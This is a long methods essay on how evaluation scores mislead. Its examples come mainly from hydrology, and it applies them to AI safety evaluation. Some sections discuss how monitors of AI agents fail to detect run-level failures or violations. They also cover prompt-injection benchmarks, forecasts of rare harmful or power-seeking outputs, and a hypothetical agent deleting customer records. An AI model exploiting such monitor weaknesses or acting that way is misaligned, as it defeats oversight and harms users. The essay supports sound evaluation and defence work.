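More data doesn't remove the problem if the hydrologist splits the record by a property of the river, such as flow level. Random splits are much safer, because two random samples of days have nearly the same mean.

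### An arid river with four bad years

The effect can also make a model look as if it has failed. Klotz and colleagues scored a neural network on an arid American basin, first year by year and then over the whole test period. Its NSE was below 0 in four of the years, and below −0.5 in two of those, but above 0.7 over the whole period.

The model scored low in those four years mainly because flow in an arid river can stay almost constant for most of a dry year, which makes that year's mean very hard to beat. Someone who saw only the yearly scores might conclude instead that the model had broken down.

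Klotz and colleagues checked this with a variant of NSE that uses the same denominator for every period. They call it the low-effort NSE, or LENSE:

$$\text{LENSE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE over the days being scored}}{\text{variance of observed flow in a fixed reference period}}$$

Klotz and colleagues used the calibration period as the reference, since it does not change when new data arrive. LENSE varied less from year to year than NSE, and its score for the whole period was within the range of its yearly scores. The two metrics also had different worst years. The worst year by LENSE, with a score of −0.5 or lower, had an NSE above 0. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the simulation was rather poor that year but flow varied a lot, which kept the NSE higher.

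Across 531 basins, LENSE was usually a little lower than NSE, except in the basins where the model did best. The researchers don't present LENSE as a replacement for NSE or as closer to the truth. LENSE is useful for comparing a model's errors in different years, while each year's NSE shows whether the model did better than always predicting that year's average flow.

They describe the effect as a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate it with students whose grades fall with study time overall but rise with study time within each exam class. Pooling NSE is safer in one way, because the pooled score can't fall below the lowest group's score.

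### KGE and a baseline that moves

KGE lacks even that protection. Suppose a river runs at about 10 units all of one year and about 12 the next, with small fluctuations. A model simulates about 12 and then about 10, but follows every fluctuation exactly. Its correlation and variability are perfect in each year, and the bias ratios of 1.2 and 0.83 give KGEs of 0.80 and 0.83. Over both years together, the total flow is exactly right, but the correlation and the KGE are both close to −1 because the model has the wetter and drier years the wrong way round.

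Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, share Schaefli and Gupta's doubts about a constant baseline and add that wet and dry years and changes in land use also shift a river's normal flow. They replace the long-term mean with a baseline that moves, such as the average flow in each block of 30 days, and calculate it separately for the observed and simulated flow. Their score, JKGE, is:

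$$\text{JKGE} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{M+V+C}{2}}$$

$M$ is the average squared relative gap between the simulated and observed baselines. $V$ and $C$ measure errors in variability and correlation, as in KGE, but only for deviations from those baselines. A model that matches every block's average but reproduces none of the variation within blocks has $M$ = 0 and $V$ = $C$ = 1, so it scores 0.

The researchers tested the score on 15 American catchments, including snowy and arid ones, with three conceptual models and several small neural networks. They trained each model on 12 years of data and evaluated it on the other eight. Training on JKGE instead of KGE improved the simulations in wet and dry years and over the full range of flows, especially as rivers fell after a peak. Blocks as short as 30 days worked well. Much shorter blocks would make the baseline too similar to the observed record to be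 useful, and with one-day blocks the two are identical.

Fifteen catchments is a small sample, and the formula as written is undefined if the river is dry for a whole block. JKGE solves a different problem from LENSE. Its moving baseline prevents a model from earning credit for variability or correlation just by following the seasons. But a model whose departures from that baseline are too large one year and too small the next can still have the right variability overall, so it may score higher on the whole record than on either year.

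### A judge that knows only which test set it is reading

The same arithmetic applies to judges that read an AI system's transcripts and estimate the probability that the system broke its rules in each one. Evaluators often score these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They turn it into a skill score by comparing it with the Brier score of always predicting the overall violation rate. This Brier skill score is NSE applied to yes-or-no outcomes.

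Suppose two test sets are the same size, and 10% of the transcripts in the first contain a violation, compared with 90% in the second. The judge can tell which set a transcript comes from, perhaps by its format, but not which transcripts within a set contain violations. It gives every transcript in the first set a 0.1 probability of a violation and every transcript in the second a 0.9 probability.

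| | Set with 10% violations | Set with 90% violations | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the judge | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Violation rate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Brier score of stating that rate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill score of the judge | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

On either set, the judge does no better than predicting that set's violation rate for every transcript. Pooling the two sets raises its skill to 0.64, because the baseline it is compared with now predicts 0.5 for every transcript.

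Pooling also makes it harder to recognise a better judge. Suppose another judge reads the transcripts and halves the squared error on both sets. Its skill is 0.5 on each set and 0.82 on the pooled data, so its lead over the judge that reads nothing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.18.

Weather forecasters have known about this problem for at least two decades. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two islands, one warmer than the other, whose weather nobody can predict. Forecasters there can only draw random temperatures from their own island's usual range, and the event they forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and pooled the results from both islands. Three widely used skill scores gave these useless forecasts positive skill, and the scores rose as the difference between the two climates grew. An accompanying conference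 paper, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (2006), calls this an example of Simpson's paradox.

They found the same effect in real rain forecasts for the United States, covering January and February from 1979 to 2003. They scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day with the equitable threat score, which compares hits with misses and false alarms after deducting the hits expected by chance. Pooling the whole country gave 0.415. Sorting locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scoring each group and averaging the results gave about 0.28. Most individual locations scored well below 0.415.

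Pooling can also change how much each part counts. In another simulation, one island's forecasts were worthless and the other's were good, with a correlation of 0.9 between forecast and actual temperature. The event was now a temperature above 2. When the good island's temperatures varied as much as the other's, the combined threat score was 0.19. When they varied three times as much, it was 0.50, although the correlation hadn't changed. The wider variation had made hot days common on that island, which supplied more than 98% of the hits. In the same way, a test set full of violations can dominate a judge's pooled score.

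Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and averaging the results if a single number is necessary. Another option is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also suggest confirming, before trusting a score, that a forecast based only on the usual frequencies gets zero. This check is easy and applies directly to judges.

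Scoring groups separately can give unreliable scores for small groups, and a few extreme scores can distort the average. In the arid basin, an average of the yearly NSEs would fall between the best and worst yearly scores, but a few dry years could pull it far down. A median, or a fixed reference like the one in LENSE, would be steadier.

### The same effect in monitors for AI agents

Developers build monitors that predict whether an AI agent's run will fail, so that they can stop bad runs early. They usually score a monitor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 matches chance, and 1 is perfect.

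*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case almost identical to that of the invented judge. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing one task once and the other nine times. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task.

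The researchers then analysed about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945. Monitors that read the first five turns of a run scored 0.69 on the pooled runs, but 0.54 when runs were compared only with others of the same task by the same model. By twenty turns, this same-task, same-model score had risen to 0.65, so the monitors did detect something about the run, but late. In another large collection of runs, they detected almost nothing even by twenty turns.

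The pooled figure is so misleading because more than 99.9% of the pairs it compares come from different tasks, in every collection the researchers examined. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found much the same when it tested whether a language model's certainty about its words predicts a correct answer. There, 99% of the pairs came from different questions, and an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled data fell to 0.58 within a question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds that if evaluators collect only one attempt per problem, they have no pairs within a problem to compare, so a high AUROC can't show that a monitor learned anything from the attempt itself.

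Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, they solved more tasks by choosing which ones to attempt than by stopping unpromising runs. Stopping runs early helped only once a monitor's AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

These studies examined failed tasks and wrong answers, not misconduct. By extension, a misconduct monitor may learn which kinds of task tend to produce violations and still be unable to tell which run contains one. That knowledge would help a developer decide where to look, but not whether to interrupt a particular agent.

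Testing on new items from the same sets would not expose the problem either. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that should flag images unlike a classifier's training images. Developers usually tune these detectors on some images from an unfamiliar dataset and check them on other images from the same one. A detector that has learned to recognise that dataset passes the check easily. When Lee and Kang held out the whole dataset, most of the reported gain disappeared. Evaluators of a judge could likewise hold out an entire test set.

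Some safety researchers separate groups for this reason. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with copies whose refusal behaviour has been removed. It reports AUROC separately for each model size because pooling sizes would mix differences in capability with differences in safety.

### Four safety tests, four rankings

Pooling also assumes that the parts measure something in common. Li, Fung and colleagues tested this by running twelve models on four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench appeared in earlier sections. The fourth, AgentDojo, hides hostile instructions in the data that an agent handles in simulated workplaces, such as a bank. These are the results for five of the models, where higher is less safe:

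| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but had the worst possible score on AgentDojo.

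The researchers summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the test found no evidence of agreement. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. The value was lower because some rankings, especially those of AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, ran partly in opposite directions, although this opposition was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

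Part of this result comes from InjecAgent, on which ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero, so its scores can't agree with any ranking. With eleven models, the analysis could also miss moderate agreement.

The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, because both test resistance to hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the worst possible score on one and the best on the other. Li, Fung and colleagues consider the scores of 1.00 genuine because rankings were similar across four of AgentDojo's five workplaces. That consistency makes it reasonable to average the four workplaces, but the scores could still result from something all four share, such as how the benchmark delivers its attacks or counts a success.

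Averaging the four benchmarks would hide such differences. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 35B, another of the twelve models, would both score 0.32, but GPT-5.4's average comes mainly from AgentDojo, while the Qwen model did worse than GPT-5.4 on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

### Scores that depend on the scoring software

Scores on two test sets can also differ because of how each set's software handles answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, checking each step from the wording of the prompt to the final average. Some single choices moved a score by more than 80 percentage points.

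On one task, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The official score excluded unreadable answers, so it was 100%. Counting all the questions made it 0.2%. With a common procedure that fixed the prompts and the reading of answers, the model scored 70.9%, so both earlier figures were far off.

On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because every request failed. The benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service running the model required a limit of at least 16. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. Raising the limit to 16 brought the score to 81.4%.

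Under the common procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the original and new orders ranged from −0.47 to 0.73 across benchmarks. Even in two pairs of tasks on nearly the same subject, the models ranked quite differently from one task to the other, largely because one gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and the other didn't.

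Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their procedure is the only correct one, since a benchmark's instructions often allow several reasonable choices. They studied tests of cybersecurity knowledge and skill, not of alignment. Technical faults such as a limit that is too short could occur in any benchmark, but how often they distort alignment scores has yet to be measured. Evaluations could differ in more ways when graders must judge intentions as well as read answers.

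### Which pooled scores stay in range

A pooled score lies between the scores of its parts if it is one sum over the items divided by another, and adding items doesn't change what the earlier items contribute. A failure rate meets this condition, but NSE doesn't because its baseline changes when days are added.

| Score | Pooled value compared with the parts |
|---|---|
| Failure rate, accuracy, mean squared error, Brier score, LENSE with one reference | Always between the lowest and the highest |
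| Precision, recall, F1 | Always between the lowest and the highest |
| NSE, Brier skill score against the pooled rate | Never below the lowest, sometimes above the highest |
| Correlation, KGE, AUROC, balanced accuracy | Can be below the lowest or above the highest |

Balanced accuracy belongs in the last row because it averages two rates that weight the test sets differently. If the judge that can only tell the test sets apart had to answer yes or no, it would label every item in one set a non-violation and every item in the other a violation. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on each set and 90% on the two sets pooled.

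A pooled figure can fall within the range of the separate figures and still describe none of them. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) studied a detector that looks for the traces of economic announcements in a price record. The share of accepted events that had never happened was 0% for US Federal Reserve meetings, 9% for jobs reports and 82% for inflation reports. The pooled share was as high as 59% mainly because most of the accepted events were supposed inflation reports. With equal weights, the average would have been 30%.

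Even plain failure rates can rank two models in the wrong order if the models completed different mixes of scenarios. Suppose Model G fails on 2% of easy scenarios and 30% of hard ones, while Model H fails on 5% and 40%. Model G is safer on both. But if G completed 100 easy and 900 hard scenarios, and H completed 900 easy and 100 hard, the pooled failure rates are 27% for G and 8.5% for H.

The mix of easy and hard scenarios can shift by accident if the software drops unreadable answers or a model runs into usage limits, as Llama 4 Maverick did on AgentHarm. Evaluators can prevent the reversal by comparing models only on scenarios that all of them completed, or by scoring easy and hard scenarios separately and combining the two rates with the same weights for every model. They should also report how many answers they dropped, since answers to the hardest scenarios may be the most likely to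 be lost.

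## Scores that depend on a few cases

Even when a hydrologist scores one river over one period, a few days can decide the result. In the invented five-day flood, days 3 and 4 supplied 8 of the 10 units of squared error. Real records are similarly uneven. Newman, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological dataset for the contiguous USA*, calibrated a standard model to 671 American basins with little human disturbance, then ranked the days in each record by squared error. These are the shares for the median basin:

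| Days with the largest errors | Share of the total squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Each record covered roughly 15 years, so the hundred worst days were about 2% of the days. In 15 basins, a single day accounted for at least half of the error.

A few cases can dominate a score mainly because the errors are squared. Suppose a model simulates 20% too little water every day. On a day with a flow of 2, its squared error is 0.16. On a flood day with a flow of 100, it is 400, as much as 2,500 of the quiet days combined. Squared errors like these have heavy tails, which means that very large values are rare but make up much of the total. In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason NSE and KGE can change so much when the record changes.

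Newman and colleagues found that days with extreme errors occur mostly in dry basins with little snow, where a few storms produce much of the year's flow. Snowmelt seems to spread the error over more days.

The ten worst days in 15 years may come from only two or three storms, so even a flood forecaster who is glad that floods dominate the score has little evidence of how the model will handle the next storm. The same days also shape the model, because modellers calibrate against squared errors. Newman and colleagues conclude that 100 or fewer days determine the best parameters in nearly all the basins.

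### Resampling whole years

Sampling uncertainty is how much a score would change if the record had covered other years. Hydrologists have only one record, so they estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which builds new records from the old one. Clark and Shook, in *Using gumboot*, describe software that does this. It divides the record into years and draws years at random until the new record is as long as the original. Some years appear several times and others not at all. It scores 1,000 such records, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scores is the 90% tolerance interval.

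Suppose a ten-year record contains one year with a great flood. In each ordinary year, the model's squared errors add up to 10 and those of the mean flow to 40. In the flood year, they add up to 200 and 400. The model's NSE over the whole record is 1 − 290/760 = 0.62. If we keep the same mean-flow guess throughout, the bootstrap gives:

| Copies of the flood year in the new record | Chance | NSE |
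|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.75 |
| One | 39% | 0.62 |
| Two | 19% | 0.57 |
| Three or more | 7% | 0.55 or lower |

The 90% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.75, so the same simulation could be satisfactory or good under the guideline thresholds of Moriasi and colleagues, depending on how often the flood appears in the resampled data.

Drawing single days would make the score look more precise than it is. Suppose all of the flood year's error fell equally on five consecutive days of one storm. A bootstrap by days would treat them as five separate pieces of evidence and leave out all five in less than 1% of the new records, instead of 35%. If the small errors on other days average out, the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.67, less than half as wide.

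The method needs blocks of data that are roughly independent. Clark and Shook chose whole years because high flow on one day usually means high flow on the next, and because a year contains every season once. If the blocks were months, a new record could have too many spring months and too few autumn months. The years begin in October by default. The program also estimates how much the interval depends on each year, since an interval based on ten years is itself uncertain.

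Resampling still can't produce a flood larger than the largest in the record. If the record covers ten quiet years, the interval will be narrow and may be badly wrong.

### When the best model is not clearly the best

When Clark and colleagues applied this method to the 671 basins, the intervals for NSE and KGE were wider than 0.10 in most of them, according to *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Hydrologists often treat much smaller gaps between models as meaningful.

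Knoben and colleagues then asked how often the bootstrap can distinguish competing models. They used 36 models with 1 to 15 parameters, which an earlier study had calibrated to ten years of flow and scored on ten others. In each of 555 basins, they calculated the interval around the best model's KGE and treated every other model whose score fell inside it as equivalent to the best. They repeated the analysis with models calibrated for low flows.

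| | Calibrated on KGE | Calibrated on KGE for low flows |
|---|---|---|
| Basins where the most widely successful model is equivalent to the best | 362 | 263 |
| Basins where the least successful model is equivalent to the best | 53 | 1 |
| Models needed to cover 95% of basins | 4 | 8 |
| Models needed to cover every basin | 10 | 19 |

Choosing the model with the highest KGE in each basin would have meant using nearly all 36 models. The model that was equivalent to the best in 362 basins had the top score in only a little over 70.

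The intervals varied greatly in width between rivers. The narrowest was on the Satsop River in Washington, where flow follows a regular seasonal pattern, and only a few models fell inside it. The widest was on Millers Creek in Texas, where irregular high flows dominate, and it included all 36. The scores could still reveal some large faults. For example, only eight of the models represented snow, and in snowy regions fewer models were equivalent to the best.

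This count probably overstates how hard it is to rank the models. In the invented ten-year record, a second model whose squared error is 10% lower every year would have an interval from 0.59 to 0.78. That overlaps most of the first model's interval, yet the second model would score higher in every resampled record. The two scores rise and fall together because both models do badly when the flood year appears twice and well when it doesn't appear. A fairer test would draw the same years for both models and calculate an interval for the difference. Knoben and colleagues bootstrapped only the best model in each basin. They acknowledge that another model's score could fall just inside the best model's interval while most of the other model's own interval lay outside it.

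Uncertainty also matters less when the gaps between scores are large, as they were in most of the basins where Gründemann and colleagues compared the National Water Model with simple baselines. Their longer records probably helped too, with up to 37 years of flow for each basin, compared with ten in the study of 36 models.

Changing how the score is calculated can also reduce the uncertainty. Lamontagne, Barber and Vogel (2020), in *Improved Estimators of Model Performance Efficiency for Skewed Hydrologic Data*, treat NSE as an estimate of the true efficiency that an endless record would give. They simulated flows for 447 watersheds so that they could compare estimates with a known true value. NSE was right on average but varied enormously from sample to sample. Taking logarithms of the flows removed almost all of this variation but made the scores much too high. Their own estimator, which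 assumes that flows within each month follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of high values), improved considerably on NSE and slightly on KGE. Its advantage depends on how well that curve describes floods, for which the record has the fewest data.

### Test items that come in groups

AI evaluators have the same problem as with the five-day flood when they write one scenario and then produce many versions of it by changing names or wording. A model that fails one version is likely to fail others. The evaluator should resample whole scenarios, just as a hydrologist would resample whole years.

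Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, made up of 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and a model fails 10% of them. If every prompt were independent, the standard error of that rate (its typical sampling error) would be about 0.95 percentage points. A textbook formula corrects it for groups:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \text{SE}_{\text{independent}}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of wordings per scenario, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

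| ρ | Standard error multiplied by | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.0% to 16.0% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.7% to 18.3% |

In the last row, the 1,000 prompts provide no more information than 50 would.

Multipliers this large occur in practice. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate grouped, or "clustered", standard errors for language model tests and the number of items a test needs to detect a given difference. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators usually report. It also warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeated attempts at one prompt therefore belong in the same group too.

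The statistical methods in *evalci* are decades old. According to the paper, evaluators lacked a standard tool that starts from a table of results for each item instead of two final percentages. With such a table, evaluators can draw the same scenarios for both models and calculate an interval for the difference, as with the two river models above. If they publish only the percentages, readers can't do this.

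Evaluators still have to decide what counts as a group. Scenarios may share a template, a simulated workplace or an author with a particular idea of misconduct. Grouping by the broadest shared feature that plausibly matters is safest, but it may leave too few groups to resample. For instance, AgentDojo has only a few workplaces, so a bootstrap over workplaces would give a very rough interval. Whatever the grouping, the interval doesn't account for kinds of scenario that nobody thought to write.

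*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist with instructions to state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the choice of test items or random differences between runs, and a warning against symmetric bars that extend into impossible values. If a model fails 2 of 100 independent trials, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. Wilson's method, a common alternative that allows for the lopsided distribution, gives 0.6% to 7.0%. The usual formula sets the upper limit too low, and that limit matters most for safety.

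### Failures too rare to see

A few extreme days dominate a squared-error score, but a single extreme failure barely changes an average failure rate. Suppose a model makes 50 minor mistakes in 1,000 attempts, such as unnecessary warnings, and then deletes a customer's records on the next attempt. The failure rate rises from 5.0% to about 5.1%, just as it would after another minor mistake.

Weighting failures by severity makes the score depend on a few cases again, as it does in hydrology. If the deletion counts as 1,000 minor mistakes, it makes up about 95% of the total, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the deletion happened during the test. It is better to leave severe failures out of the average and report their number separately, with the number of attempts and an upper bound on the rate.

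The bound matters even when the number is zero. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a model succeeds on all 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. The bootstrap can't estimate this uncertainty, because resampling 1,000 successes always gives 1,000 successes.

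Grouped attempts also weaken the bound. If the 1,000 attempts came from 50 scenarios, each worded 20 ways, and each scenario either always or never causes the failure, they count as only 50 trials without a failure. The bound is then 5.8% of scenarios. It also applies only to uses that resemble the test.

### Forecasting from probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying, which the researchers call the query's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by repeating the query many times. When the harmful output is a specific piece of text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

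Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. With $p$ for a query's elicitation probability, they calculate a score ψ for each query and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

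$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues that pattern:

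| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries, each tried once, would probably show no failure here. But the worst query among 100,000 is forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts.

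Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models (the versions before training as assistants), they forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared it with the actual highest. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

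| | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 90,000 queries instead of 900, this rose to 86%. The method did better than the bell curve on forecasts that were too low, which matter most for safety because they give false reassurance. But the average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average, so the method's accuracy also depends on a few bad cases.

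Jones and colleagues point out that ten data points make the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that a small set may miss the extreme tail. They also assume that people will use the deployed model as the evaluators did. The attackers in the misuse tests didn't adapt to the model's answers, though a determined person would. The study also forecast power-seeking actions, which are closer to the concerns of an alignment evaluation. But for an agent that works through a long task, there may be no single piece of text to look up, and repeating the task thousands of times is expensive.

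*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this work with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk. It forecasts the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds a chosen danger level. The researchers took 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each (7,725 queries) and split the queries at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. They conclude that the estimates can model the risk from unseen queries.

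The description suggests that the split was by individual wording. If so, almost all of the 309 requests would have had wordings on both sides, and the forecast would have been tested on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests. Holding out all 25 wordings of a request together would test the harder case, for the same reason that hydrologists resample whole years.

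## Tests for particular behaviours instead of overall fit

A larger sample makes a score more certain, but it doesn't show a modeller what to fix. In *Reconciling theory with observations*, Gupta, Wagener and Liu (2008) argue that a score condenses thousands of daily flows into one number, from which the modeller then tries to set every parameter. Solving for a set of unknowns takes at least as many independent pieces of information as there are unknowns. In *Parameterization and Parameter Estimation of Distributed Models*, Gupta and Wagener (2008) applied a version of a US National Weather Service model to the Blue River basin in Oklahoma. It had 11 parameters in each of 78 grid cells, or 858 unknowns.

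Gupta, Wagener and Liu want modellers to compare several features of the flow, called signatures, each chosen because theory connects it to a physical process. The modeller calculates each signature from both the observed and the simulated flow, then uses any mismatch to find the part of the model at fault. For example, if dye added to a catchment reaches the river in two pulses but the model produces only one, the model probably lacks one of the routes that water takes.

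### From a flow curve to a suspect

Many signatures come from the flow duration curve. To draw it, a hydrologist sorts the daily flows from highest to lowest and plots each one against the share of days with at least that much flow. Because sorting removes the dates, a flood that arrives a day late leaves the curve unchanged.

*A process-based diagnostic approach to model evaluation* (2008), a product of the same Weather Service project, introduced measures of three parts of this curve. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Metrics*, later used them as the bias in the highest 2% of flows (FHV), the bias in the slope of the middle of the curve (FMS) and the bias in the lowest 30% of flows (FLV). With $q_s$ and $q_o$ for points on the simulated and observed curves, and $q(20)$ for the flow that the river reaches or exceeds on 20% of days, the first two are:

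$$\text{FHV} = 100\times\frac{\sum_{\text{top }2\%}(q_s-q_o)}{\sum_{\text{top }2\%}q_o}$$

$$\text{FMS} = 100\times\left(\frac{\ln q_s(20)-\ln q_s(80)}{\ln q_o(20)-\ln q_o(80)}-1\right)$$

Here are two invented simulations of one river:

| | Observed | Simulation that is too steady | Simulation that is too wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow exceeded on 20% of days | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Flow exceeded on 80% of days | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
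| Bias in total flow | | 0% | +20% |
| Bias in the highest 2% (FHV) | | −25% | +20% |
| Bias in the middle slope (FMS) | | −57% | 0% |

The steady simulation has the right amount of water, but its floods are too small and its dry-weather flow is too high. This suggests that too much water seeps into the model's deep, slow stores instead of running off quickly. The wet simulation has the right shape but too much water at every level, so the error is more likely in the model's evaporation.

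Gupta and Wagener found these links by varying one group of parameter values at a time and seeing which signature changed. Parameters that control percolation, the seepage from upper to lower soil, changed the slope of the middle of the curve. Parameters that control the overall water balance, mainly those related to evapotranspiration, moved the whole curve up or down. A modeller with the steady simulation would therefore test the suspicion by reducing percolation, running the model again and checking whether the slope recovers while the total stays right.

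They also worked in a fixed order, from yearly and monthly water totals to daily flows and then to hourly timing. To measure timing, they shifted the rainfall record against the flow record hour by hour until the two were most strongly correlated, which gives the basin's natural delay. The capacity of one upper soil store affected both the timing and the division between fast and slow flow. A mismatch in a signature can therefore narrow down the possible causes without identifying a single one.

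Some signatures also miss faults their names suggest they would catch. FLV measures how far the low flows lie above the lowest flow on record, using logarithms. In the wet simulation, every low flow, including the lowest, is 20% too high, so the logarithmic distances don't change and FLV is zero.

Signatures also leave out information. *The Scientific Method, Diagnostic Bayes, and How to Detect Epistemic Errors* points out that a few summary statistics can rarely capture everything in data from a complex system. It proposes first using signatures to decide which models are plausible, then weighing those models against the full record, so that signatures supplement overall fit rather than replace it.

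### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Hydrologists speak of equifinality when different models, or different parameter values in one model, fit the data about equally well. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* examined it in a large sample of Australian catchments. It kept the model runs with similarly small errors and mapped them by the runoff components they simulated. It used two model structures and three error scores, including NSE and a KGE skill score, to separate the effects of model structure and score.

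Suppose two model runs each have an NSE of 0.80. In one, 70% of the river's water comes from surface runoff, and in the other, 70% comes from groundwater. Either is good enough to forecast next week's flow, but an agency deciding whether to let farmers pump from the aquifer would reach very different conclusions from them.

Many hydrologists respond by keeping all the acceptable models and treating the disagreement between them as uncertainty. That is honest if the data can't separate the models, but Gupta, Wagener and Liu call it "a lazy approach to science" when modellers haven't yet looked for features of the data that could separate them. In 2006 the hydrologist James Kirchner similarly argued that models should get the right answers for the right reasons. This matters most when conditions change. If a model fits the past only because its errors offset each other, we have no reason to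 expect it to keep fitting once the climate or land use shifts.

### Changing one input and holding the rest fixed

*HydroTuring*, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, examines models' behaviour to test why they produce their results. Its 37 probes are controlled experiments, each on one physical law: 24 on the conservation of water, seven on energy and six on momentum. The software generates artificial weather for each run, so a model can't have memorised the case, and the model isn't given the pass mark.

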